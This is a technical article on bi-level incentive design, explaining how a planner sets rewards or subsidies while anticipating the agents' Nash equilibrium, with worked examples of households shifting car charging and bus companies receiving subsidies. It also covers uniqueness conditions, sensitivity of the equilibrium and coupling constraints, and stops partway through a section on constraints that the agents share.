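# Bi-level incentive design: setting rewards in anticipation of a Nash equilibrium, and when convex relaxations are exact

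## The problem: a planner who moves first and agents who settle at an equilibrium

Bi-level incentive design is the problem of setting rewards, taxes or prices for self-interested agents when the planner who sets them can predict how the agents will respond. The agents respond to each other as well as to the incentive, so the planner has to predict the outcome of a game. The two levels are the planner's decision and the agents' game, which is a constraint in the planner's problem. *Inducing Equilibria via Incentives* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2021) gives carbon taxes and the surge prices of ride-hailing companies as examples.

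An electricity supplier has to meet whatever demand arrives at six in the evening, so it keeps generators that are cheap to own, expensive to run and idle for most of the day. Paying customers to charge their cars later can cost less than running those generators. *A No-Regret Framework for Adaptive Incentive Design* (Vasileiou, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) describes the order of moves in incentive problems generally: the planner commits to an incentive, the agents choose their actions, and the planner then pays. The commitment matters because if the supplier could cut the reward at midnight, once the cars were plugged in, customers would expect it to and would charge at six instead.

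An incentive is whatever the planner adds to an agent's payoff. It is positive for a reward and negative for a tax or a price.

### Two households and one car charger

Suppose the supplier has only two customers, and they share a charger. Household 1 moves x₁ kilowatt-hours out of the evening peak and household 2 moves x₂. Every kilowatt-hour moved saves 30 cents of generation cost, and the regulator makes the supplier split that saving equally, so each household gains 15 cents whichever of them did the moving. Moving x₁ costs household 1 a nuisance worth x₁² cents. Both households now want the charger at night, which costs each of them another x₁x₂/2 cents. If the supplier also pays p cents for each kilowatt-hour moved, household 1's payoff is

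u₁ = 15(x₁ + x₂) − x₁² − x₁x₂/2 + p·x₁

and household 2's is the same with the numbers swapped.

This is a game because each player has a set of possible actions and a payoff that depends on everyone's actions. Household 1's payoff depends on x₂, so it has to anticipate what household 2 will do to decide how much to move.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of actions from which no agent gains by changing only its own. With no reward at all, the equilibrium is for each household to move 6 kilowatt-hours. Each then has a payoff of 126 cents, and if either one switched to 5 or to 7 while the other stayed at 6, its payoff would drop to 125. The quick way to find such a point is the first-order condition: at an equilibrium, an agent's marginal gain from raising its action is zero, or not positive where the action is already zero. For household 1 that means 15 + p − 2x₁ − x₂/2 = 0. Solving this together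 with its twin for household 2 gives

x₁ = x₂ = (15 + p)/2.5.

That formula is the equilibrium response, the map from the planner's incentive to what the agents then do.

The social optimum is the set of actions that maximizes the sum of the agents' payoffs, excluding transfers. In this example, the sum is 30(x₁ + x₂) − x₁² − x₂² − x₁x₂. It reaches its maximum of 300 cents when each household moves 10 kilowatt-hours, compared with 252 cents at the equilibrium without a reward. The households move less than the optimum because neither counts the effect of its actions on the other. At the optimum, one more kilowatt-hour from household 1 saves household 2 another 15 cents and costs it 5 cents in crowding, a net benefit of 10 cents that household 1 ignores. A reward of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour equals this ignored benefit, so each household moves (15 + 10)/2.5 = 10 kilowatt-hours at equilibrium,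 which is the social optimum.

Transfers cancel in the total cost because one side receives what the other pays. The payment scheme still matters for efficiency because it affects what agents choose. Matt, Bolognani and Dörfler (2026) make this point in *Optimal Functional Incentives for Control* for a planner with a single agent. The agent chooses according to its own payoff, including the payment, and its choice need not minimize the total cost.

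### The general form

Written for any number of agents, the planner's problem is:

choose p to minimize F(p, x)
subject to G(p, x) ≤ 0
and x ∈ N(p).

The incentives are p, which may be a single number, as with the two households, or a list with one price per agent. Usually p must lie in a permitted range. The agents' actions together are x = (x₁, …, xₙ), and F is the planner's cost. For a planner who cares about the social optimum, F is minus the sum of the agents' payoffs, excluding transfers.

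G is a list of functions, one for each of the planner's requirements, and a requirement holds when its function is zero or less. If the cable to the two households can carry only 16 extra kilowatt-hours at night, then G(p, x) = x₁ + x₂ − 16. A constraint like this, which depends on the agents' equilibrium actions, is called a coupling constraint. Kim and Zhu (2019), in *Optimal Bi-level Lottery Design for Multi-agent Systems*, use coupling constraints both for physical limits, such as flow capacity, and for conditions the planner sets, such as a minimum total investment by the agents.

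N(p) is the set of Nash equilibria of the game that the agents play once they know p. In symbols, x belongs to N(p) when, for every agent i and every alternative action xᵢ′ open to that agent,

uᵢ(p, xᵢ, x₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(p, xᵢ′, x₋ᵢ),

where uᵢ is agent i's payoff and x₋ᵢ means the actions of everyone else. The whole thing is the outer problem. Apart from notation it is the form that Aussel, Salas and Schmidt (2026), in *Are Single-Leader-Multi-Follower Problems Particular Cases of Bilevel Optimization?*, use. Liu and colleagues write the same problem without G, and they place it in a class that optimizers call mathematical programs with equilibrium constraints.

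Only the planner has to satisfy the coupling constraint. The two households don't consider the cable's limit when they decide how much electricity use to move. If the supplier offers 10 cents, they will move a total of 20 kilowatt-hours and overload the cable, so the supplier has to keep the reward low enough that the equilibrium stays within the limit. By the formula, the highest such reward is 5 cents, at which each household moves 8 kilowatt-hours and the total value is 288. If the households themselves had to respect the limit, whatever one moved would leave less room for the other. They would then be playing a generalized Nash game, in which each player's set of allowed actions depends on what the others do.

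The best reward also depends heavily on whether F includes the payments. Under the 10-cent reward, the supplier pays 200 cents to raise the total value by 48. If it counted every cent paid as a cent lost, the best reward in this example would be zero. Matt and colleagues observe that the control theorists who worked on incentives in the 1980s generally ignored the planner's payments.

### When there is more than one equilibrium

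The game between the two households has exactly one equilibrium for each reward. Many games have several, and then assuming that the agents play a Nash equilibrium does not by itself determine which one they will play.

In a variant of the example, each household either joins a night-charging scheme or stays out, and staying out has a payoff of zero. Joining costs a household 3 if the other stays out and 1 if both join, perhaps because they can take turns getting up to swap the cable. The supplier offers each household that joins a reward of 2. If both join, each nets 1, so neither wants to leave. If neither joins, a household that joined alone would net −1, so neither wants to join. Both outcomes are equilibria, and they are the only ones unless households decide by coin toss.

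An optimistic planner assumes that the agents play the equilibrium that is best for the planner. That is the general form as written above, where the planner in effect picks x from N(p) along with p. A pessimistic planner assumes the worst equilibrium:

choose p to minimize the largest value of F(p, x) over all x in N(p)
subject to G(p, x) ≤ 0 for every x in N(p), with N(p) not empty.

Aussel and colleagues explain that the last clause is needed because, without it, the planner could choose an incentive under which the game has no equilibrium, and the constraint would hold vacuously.

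Optimistic and pessimistic planners can need very different rewards. In the charging scheme, a reward of 1 is enough for the optimistic planner, since joining together is then an equilibrium. The pessimistic planner must offer more than 3, because "nobody joins" remains an equilibrium at 3 or below. Any reward above 3 works, so there is no smallest reward that does.

The two versions also differ in structure. Aussel and colleagues show that the optimistic problem with many agents always reduces to a problem with a single agent. The planner guesses everyone's actions, one artificial agent improves each action against that guess, and a constraint requires the result to equal the guess. They find no such reduction for the pessimistic version, which under a mild condition is equivalent to a problem with three levels of decision instead of two.

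### Convex problems, relaxations and exactness

In a convex problem, we minimize a bowl-shaped function over a set that contains the line segment between any two of its points. Every local optimum is global, so a method that only moves downhill cannot get stuck at a worse local minimum. If the supplier could set x₁ and x₂ directly, subject to the cable limit, its problem would be convex, because its cost, x₁² + x₂² + x₁x₂ − 30(x₁ + x₂), is bowl-shaped and the permitted pairs fill a triangle.

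The outer problem is usually not convex. Aussel and colleagues note that even when every agent's problem and the planner's functions are convex, requiring x to be an equilibrium can make the feasible set nonconvex. This motivates replacing the outer problem with a convex one that is close to it.

The planner can approximate the problem by relaxing it or restricting it. A relaxation allows more than the original problem, so its optimum is at least as good for the planner. If the supplier ignores the cable, for example, it reaches a value of 300 cents instead of 288. The relaxed optimum bounds what the planner can achieve, but there may be no permitted incentive that produces the relaxed solution. A restriction allows less than the original, so its optimum is at most as good. If the supplier cautiously limits the night load to 14 kilowatt-hours, it reaches 273 cents. Any solution of a restriction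 is usable, but a better one may exist.

An approximation is exact when it has the same optimal value as the original problem and the planner can recover an optimal incentive from its solution. Letting the supplier dictate x₁ and x₂ is a relaxation, because every equilibrium within the cable limit is also a pair the supplier could dictate. The relaxation's solution is 8 kilowatt-hours each, worth 288 cents. A reward of 5 cents produces these actions as an equilibrium with the same value, so the relaxation is exact here, and the supplier could have solved this easy problem instead of the original.

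The relaxation can easily stop being exact, though. If the regulator caps the reward at 3 cents, the households move 7.2 each and the true optimum is about 276. The relaxation still returns 288 because it does not include the reward. A supplier that relied on it would target actions it cannot induce.

### A price or a rule

So far the planner has announced a number, but it can also announce a formula. Some of the earliest work on this distinction concerns electricity. *Load Adaptive Pricing* (Luh, Ho and Muralidharan, 1982) compares two ways of charging for power. In peak-load pricing, the utility publishes its prices for each part of the day in advance and keeps them fixed for many days. In load-adaptive pricing, it publishes only the rule and calculates each period's price when the period begins, from past consumption and chance events such as the weather. In the paper's model, one utility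 serves one large customer and wants to maximize the customer's satisfaction minus the cost of generation, with the bill cancelling out. A suitable rule leads the customer to consume exactly what the utility would have chosen for it.

A year earlier Ho, Luh and Muralidharan (1981), in *Information Structure, Stackelberg Games, and Incentive Controllability*, had called the general situation the "reversed Stackelberg problem". In an ordinary Stackelberg game, one player acts first and the other responds. In the reversed one, the planner still announces first, but it announces a plan for responding to the agent, so the agent acts first. They treated the player who announces first as the leader, even if that player acts second.

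Groot, De Schutter and Hellendoorn (2012), in *Reverse Stackelberg Games, Part I*, give a small example that shows how much a planner can gain by announcing a rule instead of a fixed choice. The planner controls a quantity y and the agent a quantity x. The planner's cost is (x − 5)² + y², so it would like x = 5 and y = 0. The agent's cost is y² + x² − xy. If the planner fixes y, the agent responds with x = y/2, so fixing y = 0 leads to x = 0. The best fixed choice is y = 2, which leads to x = 1 and a planner's cost of 20. If the planner instead announces the rule y = 2x − 10, the agent's cost becomes 3x² − 30x + 100, which is lowest at x = 5. The rule then sets y = 0, and the planner's cost is zero.

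The agent's cost rises from 3 under the fixed choice to 25 under the rule, and it accepts this only because the alternatives are worse. Had it stayed at x = 1, the rule would have set y = −8 and the agent's cost would have been 73. So the rule works as a threat, but carrying out the threat would also hurt the planner, whose own cost would be 80. Ho and colleagues warned that a punishment that damages the punisher may not be believed. Groot and colleagues add that contract theory usually includes a participation constraint, which lets the agent refuse any deal that leaves it too badly off, and that the reverse Stackelberg game as engineers write it mostly lacks one.

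For money payments, the gap between a price and a rule is often narrower than this example suggests. Vasileiou and colleagues consider a planner who knows the agents' costs, and agents whose costs curve strongly enough to guarantee a single equilibrium. They show that a straight-line rule, a price per unit plus a lump sum, can put the equilibrium at the planner's target and set the payment there to any amount the planner chooses. For the two households without the cable limit, the rule could be 10 cents per kilowatt-hour minus a flat charge of 100 cents. Each household then moves 10 kilowatt-hours, the supplier pays nothing net, and each household ends with 150 cents, compared with 126 without the scheme. This also removes the supplier's worry about its bill, if it can levy the flat charge.

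The general form covers rules as long as the planner picks from a family described by a few numbers; p is then the list of those numbers. Matt and colleagues study such rules for cases where the planner cannot keep adjusting a price. Their practical example is the Swiss transmission grid operator, which pays power plants and local grid companies for supporting the voltage. The payment varies with the voltage, but the payment schedule stays the same for long periods, and the participants react to the state of the grid on their own.

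### What the planner knows

To compute the 10-cent reward, the supplier had to know the exact coefficients for the nuisance each household suffers and for the crowding at the charger. Under this assumption of complete information, the planner knows the agents' payoffs and can therefore calculate N(p) for any p it considers. Kim and Zhu place optimal taxation and fixed-prize lotteries in this category.

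Most mechanism design in economics makes the opposite assumption, that each agent has a private type, some fact about its preferences or costs that the planner cannot see. The planner's main difficulty is then getting agents to report their types truthfully. Ho and colleagues give the example of a government that wants to share the cost of a public project in proportion to the benefit each participant receives. The government cannot check these benefits, so each participant has a reason to understate their own.

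The best-known remedy is the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves auction, in which each participant pays for the loss its presence causes the others. If one item is for sale and the two highest bids are 10 and 7, the higher bidder wins and pays 7, the value the runner-up forgoes. A bid determines whether the bidder wins but not what it pays, so the bidder gains nothing by misstating its valuation. In the two-household problem, nobody reports anything, and the supplier computes the households' response from a formula.

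Vasileiou and colleagues study a case between the two settings, in which the planner does not initially know the agents' costs but learns them by trying incentives and observing the resulting equilibria. The exact convex forms all assume complete information, which is a strong assumption. A supplier might plausibly have such information about a few large industrial customers, but this is less plausible for a city of households.

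### Where the problem comes from

In 1934 the German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg published the book that gave leader-follower games their name. It appeared in English in 2011 as *Market Structure and Equilibrium*. In its best-known model, one firm moves first and its rival responds. Suppose two firms with no production costs sell the same good at a price of 12 minus their total output. If they choose at the same time, each produces 4 and earns 16. If one can commit first, it produces 6 and the other cuts back to 3, so the leader earns 18 and the follower 9, and the leader's gain comes purely from having anticipated the response. In a comment on the publisher's page for the translation, the economist Eric Maskin describes the model as a precursor of subgame perfect equilibrium, the later idea that a player's plan should still be in its interest when the time comes to carry it out.

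Aussel and colleagues say that von Stackelberg only mentioned the case of a leader facing several players who also compete with one another, and they trace its study back to *Stackelberg-Nash-Cournot Equilibria* (Sherali, Soyster and Murphy, 1983). In that paper, a leading firm faces N other firms, each of which takes its rivals' output as fixed when it chooses its own. The leader chooses its output by predicting how the other firms will jointly react to it. The outer problem has the same structure, except that the leader sets a reward instead of a quantity of goods.

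Rewards entered this problem from control engineering, through a view of incentives that Vasileiou and colleagues trace to *A control-theoretic view on incentives* (Ho, Luh and Olsder, 1982). This view treats an incentive as feedback, as in a thermostat. The planner observes what the agents do, and the payment depends on what it observes, which steers the agents to the desired point. According to Matt and colleagues, researchers later that decade generally took the desired point as given and studied whether some incentive could reach it. In the general form above, the planner's cost determines the target instead.

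In *Quasi-variational inequalities, generalized Nash equilibria, and multi-leader-follower games*, Pang and Fukushima (2005) also start from electricity markets. They describe a single dominant power company, bidding in a market whose prices it can foresee, as a leader whose problem has equilibrium constraints, and they call that problem difficult and nonconvex. They focus on the case of several such companies, where each leader solves a nonconvex problem while competing with the others, and the game among the leaders may have no equilibrium.

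## How the agents' equilibrium responds to rewards

A planner chooses an incentive by comparing the equilibria that different incentives would lead to. The planner therefore has to know that each incentive leads to exactly one equilibrium, and how that equilibrium changes with the incentive. In the two-household example, a single formula showed both. A slightly different example shows what can go wrong.

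Two agents choose actions x₁ and x₂, neither of which can be negative. Their payoffs are

u₁ = p·x₁ − x₁²/2 − x₁x₂/2
u₂ = 6x₂ − x₂²/2 − x₁x₂/2.

The two agents could be bus companies deciding how many trips a day to run on the same road. Agent 1 runs a free shuttle, and its only income is the planner's subsidy of p per trip. Agent 2 earns 6 per trip from fares and gets no subsidy. Extra trips get steadily more expensive for each company, and each also loses money to congestion when the other runs more.

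### Whether an equilibrium exists

In 1952 Gérard Debreu gave conditions under which a game with continuous choices has at least one Nash equilibrium. Each agent's payoff must be continuous, and it must be concave in the agent's own action, so that each extra unit of the action adds no more to the payoff than the one before. Each agent's set of allowed actions must be convex, bounded, and include its boundary.

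*Foundations of Variational Inequalities* (Sakos, 2025) proves the result using best responses. A best response is an action that gives an agent its highest payoff, given what the others do. Under Debreu's conditions, a best response always exists, and any action between two best responses is also a best response. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then guarantees at least one combination of actions in which every agent is playing a best response to the others.

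An equilibrium may not exist, even in simple games. If each of two agents wants to do one unit more than the other, and nothing limits how much they can do, no pair of actions satisfies both. An equilibrium can also fail to exist when actions are bounded but a payoff is not concave. Suppose both agents pick a number between 0 and 1, the first wants to be as close as possible to the second, and the second wants to be as far as possible from the first. The second agent's payoff is not concave, because it is lowest at the first agent's number and rises in either direction, and at any pair of numbers at least one agent wants to change its choice.

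The bus companies can run as many trips as they like, so their action sets are unbounded. Capping agent 1 at p trips and agent 2 at 6 would not change the equilibrium, because neither agent ever gains from running more than that, whatever the other does.

### The variational inequality

Let Fᵢ(x) be agent i's marginal payoff with the sign reversed, so that it measures what a small increase in xᵢ would cost that agent. For the bus companies,

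F₁ = x₁ + x₂/2 − p and F₂ = x₁/2 + x₂ − 6.

When payoffs are concave in each agent's own action, a set of actions x* is a Nash equilibrium exactly when

F₁(x*)(x₁ − x₁*) + … + Fₙ(x*)(xₙ − xₙ*) ≥ 0 for every allowed x.

This condition is a variational inequality. Each term is one agent's rate of loss as it starts to move from xᵢ* toward xᵢ. At an equilibrium no agent gains from a small move, so no term is negative. Conversely, if x differs from x* only in agent i's action, the sum reduces to agent i's term. The inequality then means that agent i can't gain from a small move, and concavity means that it can't gain from a large one either.

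If the subsidy is 2, for example, the equilibrium is (0, 6). At this equilibrium, F₁ = 1 and F₂ = 0, so the sum is x₁, which is never negative.

If an agent's payoff is not concave in its own action, the agent might gain nothing from small changes and still gain from a large one. Ratliff and Fiez (2018), in *Adaptive Incentive Design*, therefore work with local Nash equilibria, where no agent gains from a small change. They identify these equilibria by checking that each agent's marginal payoff is zero and that its payoff curves downward in its own action. A planner that relies on a local equilibrium assumes that agents consider only small changes.

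In some games, F is the gradient of a single function, called a potential, and minimizing that function gives an equilibrium. For the bus companies, the potential is x₁²/2 + x₂²/2 + x₁x₂/2 − p·x₁ − 6x₂. It exists because an extra trip by either company lowers the other's marginal payoff by the same amount. Minimizing it does not give the social optimum, because minus the sum of the payoffs contains x₁x₂ where the potential has x₁x₂/2. When the companies' effects on each other differ, there is no potential, but the variational inequality still applies. Parise and Ozdaglar (2017) therefore use it in *A variational inequality framework for network games* to extend results that earlier authors had proved with potentials.

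### When there is only one equilibrium

Suppose x and y are both equilibria. Apply the variational inequality at x with y as the alternative, then at y with x as the alternative, and add the two. The result is

Σ (Fᵢ(x) − Fᵢ(y))(xᵢ − yᵢ) ≤ 0.

So if this sum is positive for every pair of different sets of actions, there is at most one equilibrium. This condition means that whenever the agents' actions change, marginal costs on balance rise for those who do more and fall for those who do less.

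Rosen (1965), in *Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium Points for Concave N-Person Games*, proved that the equilibrium is unique under a version of this condition that allows a fixed positive weight on each agent's term. The weighted version is called diagonal strict concavity when agents maximize payoffs and diagonal strict convexity when they minimize costs. Rosen also showed that, under the weighted condition, a process in which the agents keep adjusting their actions converges to the equilibrium from any starting point.

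For smooth payoffs there is a matrix test. Let ∇F(x) be the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the rate at which Fᵢ rises with xⱼ, and let R be a diagonal matrix that holds the weights. In the form that Vasileiou and colleagues use, the condition is that some R makes

R∇F(x) + (R∇F(x))ᵀ

positive definite at every x. A symmetric matrix M is positive definite when vᵀMv is positive for every nonzero v. With two agents, this means that the diagonal entries and the determinant are positive. The bus companies' ∇F has rows (1, ½) and (½, 1). With equal weights the test matrix has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) and determinant 3, so the equilibrium is unique.

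The weights help when one agent affects the other much more than the reverse. Suppose ∇F has rows (1, 3) and (0, 1), so agent 2 strongly affects agent 1 but agent 1 does not affect agent 2. With equal weights, the determinant of ∇F + ∇Fᵀ is −5, so the condition fails. Giving agent 2 a weight of 3 multiplies the second row of ∇F by 3, which raises the determinant to 3, and the condition holds. The equilibrium is unique whatever the weights, because agent 2's choice does not depend on agent 1's and agent 1 has only one best response to it.

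A per-unit price adds a constant to an agent's marginal payoff and leaves ∇F unchanged, so running the test once covers every price the planner might set. Vasileiou and colleagues extend this to any payment that depends only on the agent's own action and doesn't make that agent's payoff less concave.

### Why a unique best response is not enough

Aussel and colleagues point out that a game can have several equilibria even when every agent always has exactly one best response. This happens with the bus companies if p = 6 and congestion is worse, so that the loss in both payoffs is 2x₁x₂ instead of x₁x₂/2. Each company's only best response is then 6 minus twice the other's trips, or zero if that is negative, but there are three equilibria: (2, 2), (6, 0) and (0, 6).

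The companies react too strongly to each other. If agent 1 runs one trip fewer than at (2, 2), agent 2 wants to run two more, and agent 1 then wants to drop out. The matrix test fails here for every choice of weights.

Changing how strongly agents interact can also split one equilibrium into several. Parise and Ozdaglar study a race between two agents whose efforts lie between 1 and 5. Each agent works harder as its rival's effort rises, up to a point, then gets discouraged and eases off. A parameter γ measures the strength of this effect. Below γ = 0.4866 there is one equilibrium, with equal efforts. Above it there are two more, in which one agent works hard and the other does little. Total effort rises with γ in the equal equilibrium and falls in the unequal ones, so a planner who could influence γ would need to know which equilibrium the agents play to predict whether raising γ would increase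 or reduce total effort.

Parise and Ozdaglar's condition guarantees uniqueness in this race only for γ below 0.2. Conditions like theirs and Rosen's are sufficient but not necessary, so a game that fails one may still have a unique equilibrium. *Generalising Diagonal Strict Concavity Property for Uniqueness of Nash Equilibrium* (Altman, Hanawal and Sundaresan, 2016) extends Rosen's condition to more games.

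Kolstad and Mathiesen's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Uniqueness of a Cournot Equilibrium* gives a test for firms that sell the same good and choose quantities. The test uses the matrix showing how the producing firms' marginal profits respond to those firms' outputs. Under some regularity conditions, the equilibrium is unique if and only if this matrix has a positive determinant at every equilibrium. The congested bus game has the same payoffs as two such firms with strong economies of scale. Its determinant at (2, 2) is 1 − 4 = −3, so other equilibria exist. The planner has to examine the equilibria to apply this test, whereas it can check Rosen's condition without finding any.

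The equilibrium can also fail to be unique in a generalized Nash game, such as the one the two households would play if they had to respect the cable limit themselves. At a reward of 10 cents, any split of the 16 kilowatt-hours that gives each household between about 4.7 and 11.3 would be an equilibrium, because neither would want to move less and the limit would stop both from moving more. *Fair Selection of Generalized Nash Equilibria* (2026) traces such families of equilibria to active constraints that leave the equilibrium equations without enough information to determine a single solution. In *A Parametric Active-Set Algorithm for Solving Monotone Generalized Nash Equilibrium Problems*, Bemporad and Tatarenko (2026) select the equilibrium at which the shared limit has the same shadow price for every agent. For the households, that equilibrium is 8 kilowatt-hours each. Selecting it is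 mathematically convenient, but the game does not force the households to do so.

### How far the equilibrium moves

Suppose every agent's action is positive at the equilibrium, so the first-order conditions hold with equality. For the bus companies they are

x₁ + x₂/2 = p and x₁/2 + x₂ = 6.

Both must keep holding as p changes, so we can differentiate them with respect to p:

dx₁/dp + ½·dx₂/dp = 1 and ½·dx₁/dp + dx₂/dp = 0.

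The solution is dx₁/dp = 4/3 and dx₂/dp = −2/3. If agent 2 did not respond, agent 1 would add one trip for each extra unit of subsidy. But agent 2 cuts half a trip in response, which relieves congestion and leads agent 1 to add another quarter of a trip. These adjustments continue, so agent 1's total increase is 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 4/3.

The same steps work for any number of agents. At an equilibrium where every action is positive, F(x, p) = 0, and differentiating gives

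∇F · (dx/dp) + ∂F/∂p = 0, so dx/dp = −(∇F)⁻¹ ∂F/∂p.

This is the sensitivity formula. When each agent has its own price, ∂F/∂p is minus the identity matrix, so the equilibrium's response to prices is (∇F)⁻¹. Rosen's condition in its matrix form guarantees that this inverse exists.

Vasileiou and colleagues also prove lower and upper bounds on the response. If the planner could subsidize both bus companies, changing the list of prices by a distance of 1 would move the actions by a distance of at least 2/3 and at most 2, as long as both companies keep running. The upper bound matters most when the planner isn't sure of its numbers, because a small error in a price can't cause a large error in the outcome. Parise and Ozdaglar prove a similar upper bound that also holds when some agents are at the limits of their action sets.

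### Kinks where an agent stops acting

The first-order condition in terms of F is that either xᵢ > 0 and Fᵢ = 0, or xᵢ = 0 and Fᵢ ≥ 0. To find the equilibrium, we have to work out which agents are active (xᵢ > 0).

If both agents run trips, the two equations give x₁ = 4(p − 3)/3 and x₂ = 8 − 2p/3. Neither is negative when p is between 3 and 12, so the solution is valid only in that range. If agent 1 runs no trips, agent 2 runs 6, and agent 1 has no reason to run any as long as F₁ = 3 − p ≥ 0, or p ≤ 3. If agent 2 runs no trips, agent 1 runs p, and agent 2 has no reason to run any as long as F₂ = p/2 − 6 ≥ 0, or p ≥ 12. It is never an equilibrium for both to run no trips, because agent 2 would gain from its first trip.

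| Subsidy p | Agent 1's trips | Agent 2's trips | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 to 12 | 4(p − 3)/3 | 8 − 2p/3 | 4 + 2p/3 |
| Above 12 | p | 0 | p |

A subsidy below 3 has no effect, because agent 2's six trips impose a congestion cost of 3 on agent 1's first trip. Between 3 and 12, each additional unit of subsidy leads agent 1 to make 4/3 of a trip more and agent 2 to make 2/3 of a trip fewer. Above 12, agent 2 makes no trips and so can't reduce congestion further, and agent 1 adds only one trip per unit.

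The response is continuous, but it has kinks at p = 3 and p = 12. At p = 3, the slope of x₁ jumps from 0 to 4/3, so x₁ has no derivative there. Any coupling constraint on these actions has kinks at the same values of p.

The sensitivity formula still works away from the kinks if we hold the inactive agents' actions at zero and apply it to the other agents. Parise and Ozdaglar's general version covers other limits on actions, and it requires that no agent at a limit be indifferent to moving away from it. Agent 1 is indifferent at p = 3, so the formula does not apply there.

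Bemporad and Tatarenko show that this pattern holds for all games with quadratic payoffs and linear constraints that pass a slightly stronger version of the uniqueness test. As the data of the game change along a straight line, the equilibrium follows a path of straight segments, with a new segment each time a constraint starts or stops binding. Their algorithm begins with an easy game whose equilibrium is known and gradually turns it into the game of interest, solving one set of linear equations per segment. Barring ties, no set of binding constraints recurs along the path, so the process ends. But with n agents whose only constraint is that actions can't be negative, there are 2ⁿ possible sets, so this guarantee alone doesn't rule out a very long path in large games. For games with shared constraints in general, *Learning Approximate Solutions to Multiparametric Generalized Nash Equilibrium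 Problems* (2026) describes explicit formulas for the response as largely unexplored.

### One price for each agent

If the planner can subsidize only agent 1, it can move the bus companies along only one path. A subsidy of 6 takes them to (4, 4), but no subsidy to agent 1 alone takes them to (4, 5). If the planner can also subsidize agent 2, it can reach (4, 5) by paying 6.5 per trip to agent 1 and 1 per trip to agent 2.

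Vasileiou and colleagues prove a general result of this kind. Suppose each agent chooses a number from a bounded interval, the planner sets one price per agent, and Rosen's condition holds with some margin. Then the response is a smooth one-to-one map from a set of useful prices onto the interior of the action set, and its inverse is also smooth. So every combination of actions strictly inside the agents' limits has exactly one list of prices that produces it. To find that list, the planner calculates what each agent's marginal payoff would be at the target actions without the incentive, then sets the agent's price to cancel it. Outside the useful set, at least one agent's action is at a limit of its interval, and small price changes may not affect it.

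The useful prices need not form a convex set, even though the actions do. Take two agents whose actions lie between 0 and 1, with payoffs

u₁ = p₁x₁ − x₁²/2 − x₁x₂² and u₂ = p₂x₂ − x₂²/2.

Prices of (0.91, 0.1) lead to actions (0.9, 0.1), and prices of (1.71, 0.9) lead to (0.9, 0.9), both inside the limits. The average of the two sets of prices is (1.31, 0.5). At these prices, agent 2 chooses 0.5 and agent 1 would choose 1.06 but is limited to 1, so the averaged prices are not in the useful set.

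## How inequality constraints enter

The cable to the two households can carry 16 extra kilowatt-hours at night. The supplier can stay within that limit by keeping its reward at 5 cents or below, or by installing a charger that stops when the cable is full and letting the households adjust to it. These two arrangements create different games. An inequality constraint can restrict the incentive, the agents' resulting actions, or the choices open to each agent. It can also concern who takes part and who pays.

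### Limits on the incentive

If a regulator caps the reward a supplier can offer at 3 cents, it can check compliance before any household has acted. Schmidt and Beck (2023), in *A Gentle and Incomplete Introduction to Bilevel Optimization*, write such limits as linear inequalities on a list of prices. The prices that satisfy them form a convex set, so these limits add little difficulty.

A budget is a limit of this kind only if the planner's bill doesn't depend on what the agents do. A prize of 1,000 dollars costs 1,000 dollars whatever the agents do. A subsidy of p per trip costs p·x₁, and x₁ depends on p, so a cap on that bill is a coupling constraint. For the two bus companies, a subsidy of 7.5 leads to 6 shuttle trips and a bill of 45, while a subsidy of 15 leads to 15 trips and a bill of 225.

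Sugishita and Carvalho (2025), in *Complexity of Bilevel Linear and Bilevel Pricing Problems*, note that a constraint that contains none of the agent's variables, such as a cap on the incentive p, can be moved from the planner's problem to the agent's without changing the feasible solutions. The agent can't alter p, so if p respects the cap, the agent chooses as before. If p exceeds the cap, the agent has no allowed action, and the planner can't use that p.

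### Coupling constraints and the split set of subsidies

The planner can enforce a coupling constraint only by choosing a different incentive, and a suitable incentive may not exist even when the equilibrium response is unique and linear. Aussel, Lasluisa and Salas (2024), in *Cardinality Constraints in Single-Leader-Multi-Follower games*, give an example in which the planner picks a number between 1 and 2, and each of two agents responds with exactly half of it. The planner requires that at most one agent acts. Both agents always act, so no choice is feasible. They also study a version in which the planner can bar chosen agents from acting. In the example, barring the second agent would satisfy the requirement.

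In other problems, the constraint leaves some incentives available, but in separate pieces. Suppose company 2's buses seat three times as many people as the free shuttle's, and the planner wants at least 15 shuttle-loads of seats a day:

x₁ + 3x₂ ≥ 15.

| Subsidy p | Shuttle trips x₁ | Company 2's trips x₂ | Shuttle-loads x₁ + 3x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 6 | 18 |
| 7.5 | 6 | 3 | 15 |
| 12 | 12 | 0 | 12 |
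| 15 | 15 | 0 | 15 |

When the subsidy p is between 3 and 12, each extra unit adds 4/3 of a shuttle trip but removes 2/3 of a large-bus trip, or 2 shuttle-loads of seats. Total capacity is therefore 20 − 2p/3 shuttle-loads, which falls to the required 15 at p = 7.5. Above p = 12, company 2 runs no trips, so capacity is p shuttle-loads and reaches 15 again at p = 15. The planner can use any subsidy up to 7.5 or from 15 upward.

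Although the pairs of actions that satisfy the linear requirement form a convex set, the subsidies that satisfy it do not, because the equilibrium response bends at p = 12. If the response were a straight line, it could cross the requirement's boundary only once, so the subsidies that satisfy the requirement would form a single interval.

The gap matters when the planner searches for the best subsidy. Suppose it wants 12 free trips a day and minimizes (x₁ − 12)². If it raises the subsidy from zero for as long as the seat requirement holds, it stops at 7.5, with 6 free trips and an objective value of 36. A subsidy of 15 gives 15 free trips and lowers the objective value to 9.

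*On Coupling Constraints in Linear Bilevel Optimization* (Henke, Lefebvre et al., 2024) describes the same effect with a single agent, whose best response rises with the planner's choice up to a peak and then falls. A coupling constraint cuts off the peak and leaves a piece of the feasible set on each side. The paper cites Benson's 1989 theorem that the feasible set is connected when everything in the problem is linear and there are no coupling constraints.

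### Limits the agents have to respect

If company 1 has vehicles for only 10 trips a day, that limit is part of the agents' game and changes the equilibrium response. The planner can still offer subsidies above 10.5, but company 1 will run no more than 10 trips. If instead company 1 could run more and the planner had to keep it to 10, the planner could not offer more than 10.5.

A limit that the agents share gives them a generalized Nash game, like the one the households play when the charger enforces the cable limit. At a reward of 10 cents, household 1's first-order condition becomes

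25 − 2x₁ − x₂/2 = λ₁,

and household 2's is the same with the numbers swapped. The number λ₁ is household 1's multiplier for the cable limit. It is never negative, and it is zero when the cable has room to spare. It measures how much household 1's payoff would rise, per kilowatt-hour, if household 1 alone got a little more room on the cable.

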